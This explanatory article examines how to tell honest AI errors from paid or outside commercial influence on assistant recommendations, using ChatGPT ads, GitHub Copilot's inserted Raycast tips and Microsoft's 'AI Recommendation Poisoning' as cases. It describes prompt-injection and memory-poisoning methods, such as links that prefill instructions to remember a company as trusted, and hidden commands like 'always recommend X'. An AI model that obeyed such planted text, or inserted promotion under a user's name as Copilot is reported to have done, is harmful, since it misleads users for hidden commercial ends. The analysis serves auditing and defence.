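# Telling honest error from paid influence in AI answers

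## How payment can reach an assistant's answer

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in generated language. They include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the AI summaries that some search engines show among their results, and shopping agents that compare or buy products for a user. People ask them what to buy and where to stay, and several of the companies that run them (their operators) also sell advertising. When an assistant recommends something poor, the user may therefore want to know whether it made a mistake or somebody paid for the recommendation.

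Suppose a user asks an assistant for a quiet hotel within walking distance of the centre of Santa Fe, New Mexico. The assistant recommends one and describes its courtyard, but the hotel is on a main road, and the answer omits a quieter, cheaper one two streets away. The assistant may have relied on old reviews, which would be an honest error. The hotel may have paid the operator, or the operator may run its own booking service and favour the hotels listed there. The hotel's marketing agency may also have written web pages for AI systems to find, possibly without the operator's knowledge. Any of these could produce the same answer.

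### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is built around a large language model, which calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is in a given text. The software selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so asking the same question twice can produce two different hotel recommendations.

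Whether an answer mentions a given hotel depends partly on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, from which it learns, among other things, to associate Santa Fe with particular hotels. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of material, typically sample answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds the way they want.

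The rest depends on the text available to the model at that moment, which developers call the context. It usually holds much more than the user's question. The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first. The software may add notes about the user from earlier conversations (stored memory). If the assistant searches the web, it sends a query, fetches some pages and copies passages from them into the context (retrieval). In the hotel case, the context might contain the question, two pages of instructions, a note that the user travels with a dog, and excerpts from four travel sites. The user typically sees only the question, the answer and perhaps some links. Other software can place product cards or advertisements around the finished text.

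### Where a commercial interest can enter

Money could change the outcome at each of these stages. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a 2026 paper by Qiu and Mei of the University of Michigan, therefore treats advertising in AI systems as an intervention in generation, to be judged against what the model would have produced without it.

Payment can change the model itself through training data and fine-tuning. An operator could fine-tune a model on sample answers that favour a partner's hotels. The preference would then be in the weights, and nothing in the context would mention the partner. A preference could also arise less deliberately, without any agreement with the operator, if the original training data contained a lot of promotional text about a hotel.

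Payment can influence an answer far more easily through the system prompt. An operator could add one line telling the model to prefer partner hotels where they fit the request, apply it only in some countries, and delete it the next day. The user would not see the line or its removal.

Outsiders can also influence retrieval. Marketers already practise generative engine optimisation, which means preparing web pages so that AI systems are more likely to draw on them. Qiu and Mei cite research showing that this can make chosen sources more visible in a model's responses. A hotel can do this without paying the operator. An operator could also sell access to retrieval. In one design from the research literature, advertisers compete for individual segments of an answer, and the system retrieves the winning advertisement for each segment by bid and relevance.

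Stored memory carries influence into later conversations. A note that the user likes a certain hotel chain, for example, will tilt later answers about hotels. ChatGPT has a small documented path of this kind. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to the assistant's memory. However, a user can share an ad with ChatGPT to ask about it, and ChatGPT can refer back to that conversation in future chats if the chat-history setting is on. The user starts this exchange, and OpenAI states that advertisers do not influence what ChatGPT answers about a shared ad. Still, sharing the ad moves the advertiser's words from the advertising system into material that later answers may draw on.

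The order of products matters when an assistant displays product cards or passes a list to a shopping agent. Qiu and Mei review evidence that shopping agents favour certain list positions and products the platform endorses, and that sellers can shift market share by rewriting their product descriptions. An operator that sold higher positions would therefore be selling some influence over the agent's choice, even if it left the model unchanged.

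Researchers have designed token-level auctions, in which advertisers bid to influence the text as the model generates it. Other proposals let the model finish an answer without advertisements and then insert the paid material. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented production system that openly auctions places inside the generated text.

None of these routes requires the answer to name the sponsor. An answer that describes central hotels as noisy will help a resort on the edge of town, and a search for brand names would find nothing. Qiu and Mei point to evidence that a model's framing can change people's attitudes even when the factual content stays the same.

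The advertising slot beside the answer is the entry point users can see, and it is where the large operators run their documented advertising business.

### ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out a principle of "answer independence", under which advertisements do not influence the answers and OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Advertisements are always labelled and kept separate from the answers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you."

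OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, among logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. More expensive plans carry no ads, and Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages and features. By 11 August, the ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). A rollout to 31 European countries followed later that month (TechCentral.ie, *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*, 2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers to date and over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

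Advertising revenue has grown too. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, put the company's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI's goals were $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

In the ordinary format, one advertising unit appears below the answer. OpenAI's system chooses it based on the topic and apparent purpose of the conversation, the advertiser's material and the bids. If the user has personalisation switched on, the system can also use past chats and stored memory. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auctions. The conversation therefore feeds both the system that writes the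 answer and the one that picks the advertisement. OpenAI promises that information goes from the conversation to the advertising system but not back. According to its help page, the two systems are separate and ChatGPT cannot by default see the advertisements on the user's screen.

The way advertisers pay affects the operator's incentives. Qiu and Mei describe a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which the runner-up's bid helps set the winner's price and advertisers are charged either per thousand views or per click. By the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or outcomes. Revenue from these campaigns depends on what users do after reading an answer, so an answer that made the advertised product more attractive would be worth money to OpenAI. This incentive is a reason to check that ads are kept separate from answers, but it is not evidence that the separation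 has failed.

OpenAI has changed several details of the arrangement since February. In late June it shortened the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the unit to the right-hand side, according to SEO-Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026). In January OpenAI had ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The later help page still bars them near sensitive topics, including personal health, and excludes political advertising, but it accepts some health and financial advertisers that meet its criteria. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and mid-August. In October OpenAI added a format with several pictures, which runs while ChatGPT is generating an image and disappears when the image is ready. By the end of that month it had opened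 multi-image advertisements to all advertisers and was introducing a wider card that takes up more of the conversation on desktop screens, according to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*.

The largest departure from the simple advertising box came on 16 September, when OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" with selected advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation about the product with an agent that a business sponsors. The advertiser gives the agent instructions and product feeds, which supplement a profile that OpenAI builds by crawling the advertiser's website, as Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) had described in August. This is an open use of the system-prompt route, since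 a business pays and its instructions shape what a model writes. The conversation carries a label, and OpenAI calls it "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the chat in which the user clicked, in a statement quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*.

### The other large assistants

Qiu and Mei compared the operators' official documentation as of May 2026 and found the following for products other than ChatGPT.

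| Assistant | Commercial content | What the operator states |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertising block below the answer | The whole conversation in a session can trigger an advertisement, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary | Existing advertising auctions make the selection |
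| Meta AI | Shopping mode; conversations may inform advertising elsewhere on Meta's platforms | Discloses no paid placement or advertiser ranking inside the chat |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | An algorithm ranks the listings, and advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses, no unsolicited third-party product placements |

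Anthropic, which makes Claude, makes the broadest commitment of the group, ruling out both visible ad slots and paid influence on the text. Microsoft and Google generally follow OpenAI in labelling ads and making them visually distinct from the answer, but their separation is somewhat less clear. Microsoft's Copilot has an "ad voice", explanatory language that connects the ad to what the user has been discussing, and in some markets Google's ads appear inside the block that contains the summary. A user skimming the page could plausibly mistake either for part of the answer.

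The comparison leaves out several well-known assistants, including Google's Gemini app, Grok and DeepSeek, because Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of a paid advertising product in them. This absence offers less assurance than Anthropic's position, since an operator that has made no promise about advertising can introduce it without breaking one.

### What the promises leave open

For the main documented advertising products, operators either promise to keep paid material out of the answer itself or at least design the product to do so. Among operators that carry advertisements, OpenAI makes the most explicit promise, saying that advertisers "have no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses". Read literally, this covers an advertiser's influence at every entry point, from fine-tuning to the product list. It does not cover a hotel that writes pages for retrieval and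 pays OpenAI nothing, nor does it address whether an assistant might favour its operator's own services.

OpenAI has offered some evidence that the arrangement works. In a March update, reproduced in *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement, the company reported that advertisements had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed them at low rates. In August it described the trust measures as still strong. But these figures measure how people feel about the product, and users who never noticed a paid recommendation would have no reason to lose trust. The figures would therefore look much the same whether or not the answers were independent.

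The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* draws on an argument by Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted its responses to favour a product without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process. The centre also doubts that advertisers will stay content with a labelled box when the appeal of ChatGPT lies in the conversation. But an operator whose users rely on it for personal decisions has good reason to resist selling its answers, since it could lose a great deal if someone found out, and OpenAI says that it puts trust ahead of revenue. Both arguments concern motive, and neither can establish how a particular answer came about.

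OpenAI's mock-up from January shows a conversation about travelling to Santa Fe, with a sponsored listing for desert cottages. A user can see that the listing is labelled, dismiss it, and ask why it appeared. If the answer above the listing names a hotel, the user has only OpenAI's word that no advertiser put it there, and it is unclear how anyone outside the company could verify this.

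## Honest error, paid influence and the cases between them

Four kinds of cause could explain why the answer included the noisy hotel in Santa Fe. An honest error is a wrong or worse answer that nobody intended or paid for. Paid influence is a change in an answer that happens because someone gave the operator money or another benefit. Self-preference means an operator's assistant favours the operator's own products, such as its booking service, without outside payment. Outside steering means a third party changes answers through web pages, links or stored memory, without the operator's agreement.

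Qiu and Mei also distinguish paid advertising from self-preferencing and third-party steering. They argue that the three can look alike to an observer but call for different responses: disclosure for advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preferencing, and platform security for third-party steering.

Some harder cases depend on who received the money. Suppose a hotel pays an agency to write web pages for AI systems, and the pages change the answer. Money has played a part, but the operator received none of it, so this is outside steering. The guest ends up in the same noisy room whether the operator sold the recommendation or someone slipped it past the operator.

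The words "another benefit" matter as well, because an operator could favour a retailer that buys a lot of its software and still truthfully deny that anyone had paid for a recommendation.

### Accuracy, cause and intent

People who distrust a recommendation often treat three separate questions as one: whether the recommendation is wrong, what caused it, and whether anyone intended it. Each question needs its own evidence, because resolving one rarely resolves another.

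A paid answer can be accurate. The hotel that pays may really be the quietest in the centre, and the assistant may describe it correctly. Qiu and Mei accept that commercial influence can help people who have too many options and too little time by bringing relevant products to their attention. The user still has a reason to want to know about the payment, because it affects how much checking the recommendation deserves.

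An AI answer can be badly wrong even when nobody has paid to influence it. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, classify the ways language models produce false or misleading text without anyone planning it. A model can merge facts about two different things, invent a source, flatter the user, or present one opinion as if everybody shared it. It can also give worse answers to questions with typing errors in them. In one of their examples, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger who asked about discounts that he could apply for reimbursement after flying. That mistake concerned money and appeared in the company's own sales channel, but it hardly benefited the company.

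Several of these faults could look like favouritism. An assistant that merges two hotels might say the noisy one has its neighbour's courtyard, and an assistant that repeats one travel writer's taste as the general view might leave out half the town. Li and colleagues also stress that an answer can pass a fact-check and still mislead by simplifying or omitting things. A fact-check alone therefore cannot rule out bias, paid or unpaid.

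A model can also favour a brand because the brand is common in its training data. Training makes a model more likely to produce text that resembles that data. If a hotel chain appears in thousands of travel articles and an independent inn in a dozen, the model will probably name the chain more readily when a user asks where to stay. This can happen without anyone paying the operator or the operator intending it. The chain's advertising may have helped to put its name in those articles, but if the resulting bias makes the answer worse, it is still an honest error, provided that nobody planted the text to reach the model.

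Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because people can intend one step and not the next. An engineer may deliberately build a promotional feature that a bug then causes to appear where nobody intended. Such a case involves both an error and a commercial purpose, so it can't be classified as just a mistake or just an ad.

### Generative engine optimisation

Steering assistants from outside has become a trade, called generative engine optimisation, in which marketers write web content so that assistants favour it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the work into two tasks. The first is to get the text into the model's context. When an assistant searches the web, its software scores pages by how well they match the query and passes only the best few to the model, so marketers write many versions of a passage to match the different ways users might phrase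 a question. The second task is to make the text change how the model describes or ranks the product. In their example, a user travelling to Los Angeles asks for the best things to do, and optimised posts on several sites make the French dip sandwich a top recommendation.

The limit on the number of pages can cause sudden changes in answers. If the software takes ten pages, the page in eleventh place has no effect on the answer. If its score rises slightly, the page can enter the context, and the product may then appear in answers to many users although the product itself has not changed.

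Firms such as Profound and AirOps sell this kind of visibility. According to Wen and colleagues, such a firm working for a skincare brand tracks how often different assistants mention the brand when someone asks for the best moisturisers. It then uses a language model to write more material and distributes it on sites those assistants tend to cite, including Reddit.

Experiments suggest that the techniques can work. Qiu and Mei cite one in which adding citations, quotations and statistics made sources up to about 40% more visible in generated answers. In another, manipulated web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular product when researchers asked it about cameras. Wen and colleagues compared five academic studies, including both of these, and found that all five assumed the optimised text was already among the candidates for retrieval. A marketer on the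 open web can't be sure of that, so the experiments are better evidence of what a page can do once an assistant finds it than of how often that happens. Only the Bing study queried a live assistant, and it used test websites.

Optimisation doesn't always make answers worse. Wen and colleagues distinguish benign practitioners, who make facts clearer and add legitimate citations, from malicious ones, who invent statistics and endorsements or insert commands such as "always recommend X". Both want visibility, but only the benign ones stay truthful in pursuing it. A hotel that publishes honest noise measurements might well improve the answer about Santa Fe. At the other extreme, Wen and colleagues mention an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor about a 2026 case in China, in which poisoned content allegedly led language models to recommend fictitious or low-quality products.

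This somewhat complicates the definition of outside steering, which requires that the operator did not agree to it. An operator that searches the web expects site owners to write pages they hope it will find, so it has arguably accepted clear and truthful pages in advance, but it has not accepted hidden commands to its model. A large amount of promotional writing falls between the two. Operators have different rules for such writing, or none, and the label "outside steering" fits it only loosely.

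### Measuring influence as a difference

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence without reference to accuracy. They start from the probability that an assistant recommends a product, or that the user selects it, and subtract what that probability would have been without the intervention:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, such as the noisy hotel, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, which includes the conversation and the situation. The vertical bar means "given". Pi (π) is the commercial intervention, for example a line in the system prompt that favours partner hotels, and ∅, the symbol for an empty set, means no intervention. P is a probability between 0 and 1. Qiu and Mei call the whole difference an average treatment effect, the term medical researchers use for the average difference a drug makes.

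Suppose an assistant answers the Santa Fe question many times, for the same kind of user and in the same context. It names the hotel in 20% of its answers without the line about partners and in 35% with it. The commercial influence is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The same calculation works for an omission. If the quieter, cheaper hotel appears in 30% of answers without the line and 18% with it, the difference is −0.12.

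The term "do" comes from the study of causes. It means setting a condition deliberately and leaving everything else alone, rather than observing cases where the condition happens to hold. Suppose the operator uses the partner line only for people who ask for a quiet hotel, and this hotel appears in 35% of their answers and 5% of other users' answers. Comparing the two groups would show a gap of 30 points. Half of that gap would exist without the line, because people who ask for quiet hotels tend to get different recommendations. The line itself accounts for the other 15 points.

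Under this definition, a sponsor who pays for a line that changes nothing has bought no influence, although most users would still want to know about the deal. An intervention can count even if nobody intended its result, because Qiu and Mei require only that the shift serves an identifiable commercial interest. Their "commercial influence" therefore includes self-preference and outside steering as well as paid influence. To call the influence paid, one also has to trace the intervention to a benefit the operator received.

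### From product mentions to preferences

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers according to what it acts on. The first tier is product mentions, such as a named hotel, a branded object in a generated picture or a particular software library in generated code. These are visible in the output, so an auditor can search for them. Finding a hotel's name gives the auditor a starting point, but it doesn't show why that hotel was named or which one would otherwise have appeared.

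Framing is harder to observe, because the sponsor's name need not appear. An assistant might tell someone who wants to get fit to invest in a good treadmill, after payment from the company that dominates the treadmill market. It might suggest that a tired user has a vitamin deficiency and say little about sleep, with a supplement manufacturer as the sponsor. Qiu and Mei represent framing by adding a variable X, the product category or narrative that the answer brings forward:

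P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c)

The sign Σ (sigma) means adding up the results over all possible categories. Suppose that 20% of answers about fitness at home normally concentrate on treadmills, and that 40% of their readers choose the dominant brand. Nobody chooses it after reading the other answers. The overall chance that a reader chooses the brand is then 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. If the brand's sponsorship raises the share of treadmill answers to 50%, the chance becomes 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The sponsor has more than doubled its chance of a sale without any extra mention of its name. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare whole sets of answers with and without the intervention and notice what is missing. According to Qiu and Mei, existing measures of answer quality mostly detect distorted facts and miss absent alternatives.

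An assistant can also redirect what the user does next by suggesting a link, proposing a follow-up question or choosing which service to search. When a travel agent program searches Expedia instead of Booking.com, a hotel that lists its rooms only on Booking.com has no chance of appearing. Qiu and Mei call this total foreclosure and contrast it with an ordinary search page, where a demoted competitor is still somewhere on the list. The answer's text may be accurate and balanced. "Check reviews before buying", for example, is sensible advice that can also send customers to a particular review site. An auditor has to establish that the user, or the agent acting for the user, would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

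At the deepest tier, an assistant shapes the user's long-term preferences. An assistant that favours one hotel chain for many months might change what the user looks for in a hotel, and the user will probably think their own taste has developed. No single conversation would show this, so researchers would have to follow people over time and separate the assistant's effect from the effects of advertisements, friends and hotel stays. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence that deployed systems do this for commercial reasons. They consider it plausible because related experiments have found that conversations with language models can durably reduce conspiracy beliefs and that biased writing assistants can shift opinions.

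The order from easy to hard is a useful approximation. Qiu and Mei point out that a logo hidden in a generated image may be harder to detect than a shift of framing in text, and that a single answer can combine several tiers. Difficulty also depends on the observer. A user cannot see which booking service an agent searched, but the operator's software will normally record it, whereas a change of emphasis in a paragraph leaves no comparable record. An auditor with access to the operator's records may therefore find redirection more easily than framing.

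### Whether a baseline exists

The formula requires a second set of answers, the ones the assistant would have given without the intervention. These are easy to define for many interventions because someone can remove the intervention. An operator can delete the line about partner hotels or withdraw a paid document from retrieval, then run the same request again. If it fine-tuned a preference into the model, it can use the version from before that round of training, if it kept a copy.

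Commercial influence is harder to isolate when it shaped the whole of training. An operator might select much of its training text through deals with travel publishers, then reward the model for answers that led users to return or buy something. There would be no copy of the model from before those choices to compare it with. The operator could in theory train a second model without them, at enormous cost, but that model would also differ in other ways. Even training for helpfulness is partly commercial, since helpful assistants attract subscribers.

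For framing, Qiu and Mei treat the neutral baseline as an open problem. A usable baseline would have to hold up under both random variation and changes in the wording of the question. Commercial framing and the model's unpaid biases also both work through emphasis and omission. In a small test, Wen and colleagues put 30 information-seeking questions, along with paraphrases of them, to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. For the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of websites that the answer cited. A baseline must therefore be a distribution over many answers, because an auditor who compares only two answers may be measuring the effect of a small change in wording.

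The effect of outside steering is also hard to measure on the open web, because there is no marketing-free answer to compare against. In a laboratory, researchers can add one optimised page to a fixed collection of documents and measure what changes. The web already contains everybody else's marketing, so an assistant that ignored one hotel's promotional pages would still be reading its rivals'.

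An auditor could look for an external standard instead, such as another company's assistant or a panel of people who know Santa Fe well. Both comparisons are informative, but neither isolates the effect of a payment, because two assistants differ for many reasons and local experts may disagree with an answer that nobody paid for. If the purpose is to identify paid influence, it makes more sense to ask what this assistant would have said if this deal had not existed and everything else had stayed the same. That baseline is well defined in principle, even for a deal that affected training, though it may be impossible to reproduce in practice. It is also not necessarily neutral, since an assistant with no paid influence can still favour the large chains.

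This solution works less well for self-preference, because there may be no separate deal to remove. If an operator has trained a model largely on material about its own products from the beginning, auditors have to choose a baseline, and those who choose differently can reasonably report different amounts of bias.

### App suggestions in ChatGPT, December 2025

In early December 2025, before OpenAI had launched advertising in ChatGPT, users began posting screenshots of what looked like advertisements. TechSpot (2025) reported that Kol Tregaskes, an AI enthusiast, had shared one showing the words "Find a fitness class" and an invitation to connect the Peloton app during an unrelated conversation. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the start-up Hyperbolic, received the same suggestion and asked whether ChatGPT was "already showing ads". Within days, subscriber Benjamin De Kraker was asking about BitLocker,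 the Windows disk-encryption tool, when ChatGPT displayed a link to the retailer Target (Gizmodo, 2025). The prompt read "Shop for home and groceries. Connect Target", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI insists its shopping suggestions shouldn't be seen as advertising*.

Users reasonably concluded that companies had paid for these placements. The prompts named a brand, invited the user to shop or sign up, and had nothing to do with the conversation. An irrelevant suggestion is easier to explain if someone other than the user wanted it there. EMARKETER's *Did a phantom Peloton ad just preview the future of ChatGPT advertising?* noted that the episode coincided with reports that OpenAI was testing ad placements in its Android app.

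OpenAI's staff denied that the prompts were ads. Daniel McAuley, who led its data work, said "there's no financial component" to the Peloton prompt but conceded that its lack of relevance made the experience bad and confusing. He wrote that the Target prompt was "not an ad" and that OpenAI was trying to help users discover apps from its pilot partners. TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". It also quotes Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who agreed that anything that feels like an ad needs care, admitted that "we fell short", and said that OpenAI had switched off this kind of suggestion.

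An outsider could check part of this account, because OpenAI had already documented the suggestions when it announced apps in ChatGPT that autumn. It said it might suggest an app when relevant, and gave the example of the property site Zillow appearing in a conversation about buying a home. Gizmodo also argued that OpenAI would be unlikely to hide a real advertising launch, because investors would welcome the revenue. OpenAI did announce its advertising openly the following month, which supports that argument for a general programme but is weaker evidence against a private arrangement with one partner.

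OpenAI and Target also had a publicly known commercial tie. On 19 November, OpenAI (2025) had announced the Target app as part of a wider partnership, under which Target uses OpenAI's models in its business and has given ChatGPT Enterprise to 18,000 employees at its headquarters. Target was therefore a paying customer, but no available evidence shows that it paid for suggestions in other people's conversations. Nobody outside the companies could read the contract or see what made the software choose Target. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor complained that it was difficult to understand why some apps appeared more often than others.

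On this evidence, the suggestions fit self-preference best, since OpenAI was promoting its own app platform. Showing Target to somebody with a question about disk encryption was an honest error in judging relevance. The denials covered only whether companies had paid. Many users objected more broadly that a product they already paid for had started promoting shops to them, which OpenAI's statements largely confirmed.

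### Copilot's tips, March 2026

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. A programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", which includes a written description for colleagues. In March 2026 a colleague of Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, asked GitHub's Copilot assistant to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and also added a sentence to the description, recommending that readers use Raycast, another company's application launcher, to start Copilot tasks from their computers. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reported that a search for the phrase returned more than 11,000 pull requests.

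Manson took the sentence for an advertisement, but it was unclear who had placed it. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News proposed several theories within hours. Some supposed that Microsoft had sold the space. Others suspected Raycast's own software, or prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. In *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, pavo-etc, the developer who started the thread, suggested that a hostile advertising campaign might have poisoned the model's training data. In the terms used above, these theories included paid influence and two forms of outside steering.

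The participants then found evidence that narrowed the choice. The underlying text of the pull requests contained a hidden marker, "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS". Similar tips promoted Copilot's connections to Slack, Teams and Jira. The link in the Raycast sentence led to GitHub's own instructions, not to a Raycast sales page. One person thought an example on GitLab, a competing site, pointed to Raycast as the source, but another noticed that it had been imported, apparently from GitHub. Thousands of identical sentences with a marker in front of them also suggest that ordinary software was pasting in a prepared text. A model that had absorbed a preference for Raycast from its training data would probably have varied its wording.

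A Raycast employee wrote in the same thread that the company had first learnt of the tips there. Windows Latest reported that Raycast's developers denied having any advertising arrangement with Microsoft. The site also published a statement from Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice-president for developer relations, who blamed a "programming logic issue" and said that GitHub had no plans to include advertisements. According to Microsoft, Copilot was supposed to add tips only to pull requests that it had created itself. On 24 March GitHub had announced that users could call Copilot into existing pull requests, and Copilot then added tips to pull requests that people had written.

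Other statements from GitHub emphasized the bug less. Tim Rogers, a product manager, said the team had included tips in Copilot's own pull requests to teach developers new ways to use it. Looking back, Rogers called this "the wrong judgement call" in a comment that users reposted under bundie's *Over 1.5 million GitHub PRs have had ads injected into them*. In a longer statement in TechRadar's *'This is horrific': GitHub kills Copilot pull-request ads after user backlash*, GitHub said it had highlighted its Raycast integration "as part of a broader set of product tips".

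These accounts are compatible, because GitHub wrote the tips deliberately and a mistake then spread them further than GitHub had planned. The two figures reflect the same distinction. The 1.5 million figure includes every pull request with the hidden marker, and one programmer objected that Copilot had opened most of them itself. The 11,000 figure covers pull requests containing one sentence, the Raycast tip.

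No one has shown that the sentence was false, and GitHub did offer a connection to Raycast. The complaint was that Copilot had put it under a human author's name, where colleagues could take it for that person's recommendation. This was clearly commercial influence in Qiu and Mei's sense, because without the feature these descriptions would hardly ever have mentioned Raycast. The cause was mainly self-preference, since the tips promoted Copilot, but Raycast also got a free benefit. Payment seems unlikely, since both companies denied it and the link led back to GitHub's documentation. However, both would also have had a reason to deny a deal, and no outsider could inspect their agreements.

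### Recommendation poisoning, February 2026

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft described a practice that users had mostly not noticed. Websites were offering "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in from the link's web address. The prompt contained a request for a summary of the page and a further instruction, such as to remember the company as a trusted source for future conversations. If the assistant complied, it stored a note in its memory and from then on treated it as the user's own preference. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

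The researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts were instructions to treat a site as authoritative, while the most aggressive inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including the software package CiteMET, whose promoters advertised such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

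Visitors had little reason to be suspicious, since they saw a convenient button and then a summary. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance director who clicks such a button, forgets it, and weeks later commits millions to a supplier that the assistant strongly recommends. The report documents no real purchase of this kind. Microsoft also withheld the names of the 31 companies, so readers cannot ask them for their side or repeat the count.

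This case has the clearest evidence of intent of the three, because the writer's aim is stated in the instruction. Nobody paid the operators, so it does not count as steering. Its effect is much less certain. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often assistants changed their recommendations, which is the difference Qiu and Mei's formula requires. It acknowledges that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot. Microsoft sells both an assistant and security software, so it has some interest in presenting the threat as serious and its own protections as effective. Still, anyone can easily verify the method by reading the address behind such a button before clicking it.

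Users can also look for planted memories. Microsoft advises them to open their assistant's settings, read what it has stored and delete anything they do not recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and give references. Wen and colleagues are sceptical of such explanations because the same hidden process produces both the answer and its justification. The list of saved memories is better evidence, at least for influence that works through memory. Users can find a planted sentence there, but they cannot tell from the list which earlier recommendations would have been different without it.

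## Why one answer cannot show its own cause

In the disputes over Peloton, Raycast and the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the most useful evidence came from outside the answers: product documentation, a hidden marker and the text of a link. Most users who get a poor recommendation have no such evidence. If an error and a payment can produce the same words, and the user sees only those words and has no baseline answer to compare them with, the answer may make one explanation more likely but cannot establish which is correct. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

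### The same words from different causes

An assistant can favour big brands without anyone paying it to. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 shopping questions to versions of GPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with and without web search, and collected 19,200 answers about Italian markets such as insurance and travel. The assistants cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. An audit like this cannot show whether an assistant prefers a brand for its name or for what its pages say, so the researchers also gave four models five product pages to rank and replaced the real names on one page with invented ones. That page fell in the ranking although its facts were the same.

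Payment can bias answers in the same direction. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product almost twice as expensive as the alternative in 83% of cases. Outsiders can also influence answers by planting web pages. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a single planted page could get a model to recommend a fake business or product, though only when it was at the top of the retrieved list. Models were most vulnerable on everyday choices such as restaurants, and longer reasoning made them more vulnerable.

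A reader who knows that an advertisement was present still cannot tell whether it caused a particular answer. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reported a controlled test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, or 476 of every 1,000 responses. If the advertisement never discouraged a model from choosing the drug, about 350 of those 476 would have chosen it anyway. The odds are therefore nearly three to one that the advertisement made no difference to any particular one of them.

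### Whether the wording gives promotion away

Advertising often has a distinctive style, so software might be able to recognise paid passages by it. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a public collection of about 45,000 answers. Roughly 31,000 came unaltered from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, and language models had inserted an advertisement into the other 14,000. The researchers trained detectors on these answers, then had models write new advertisements meant to escape detection. The hardest style to detect was covert and rational, in which the model had to give sensible reasons for choosing the product and hide the promotion as smoothly as possible.

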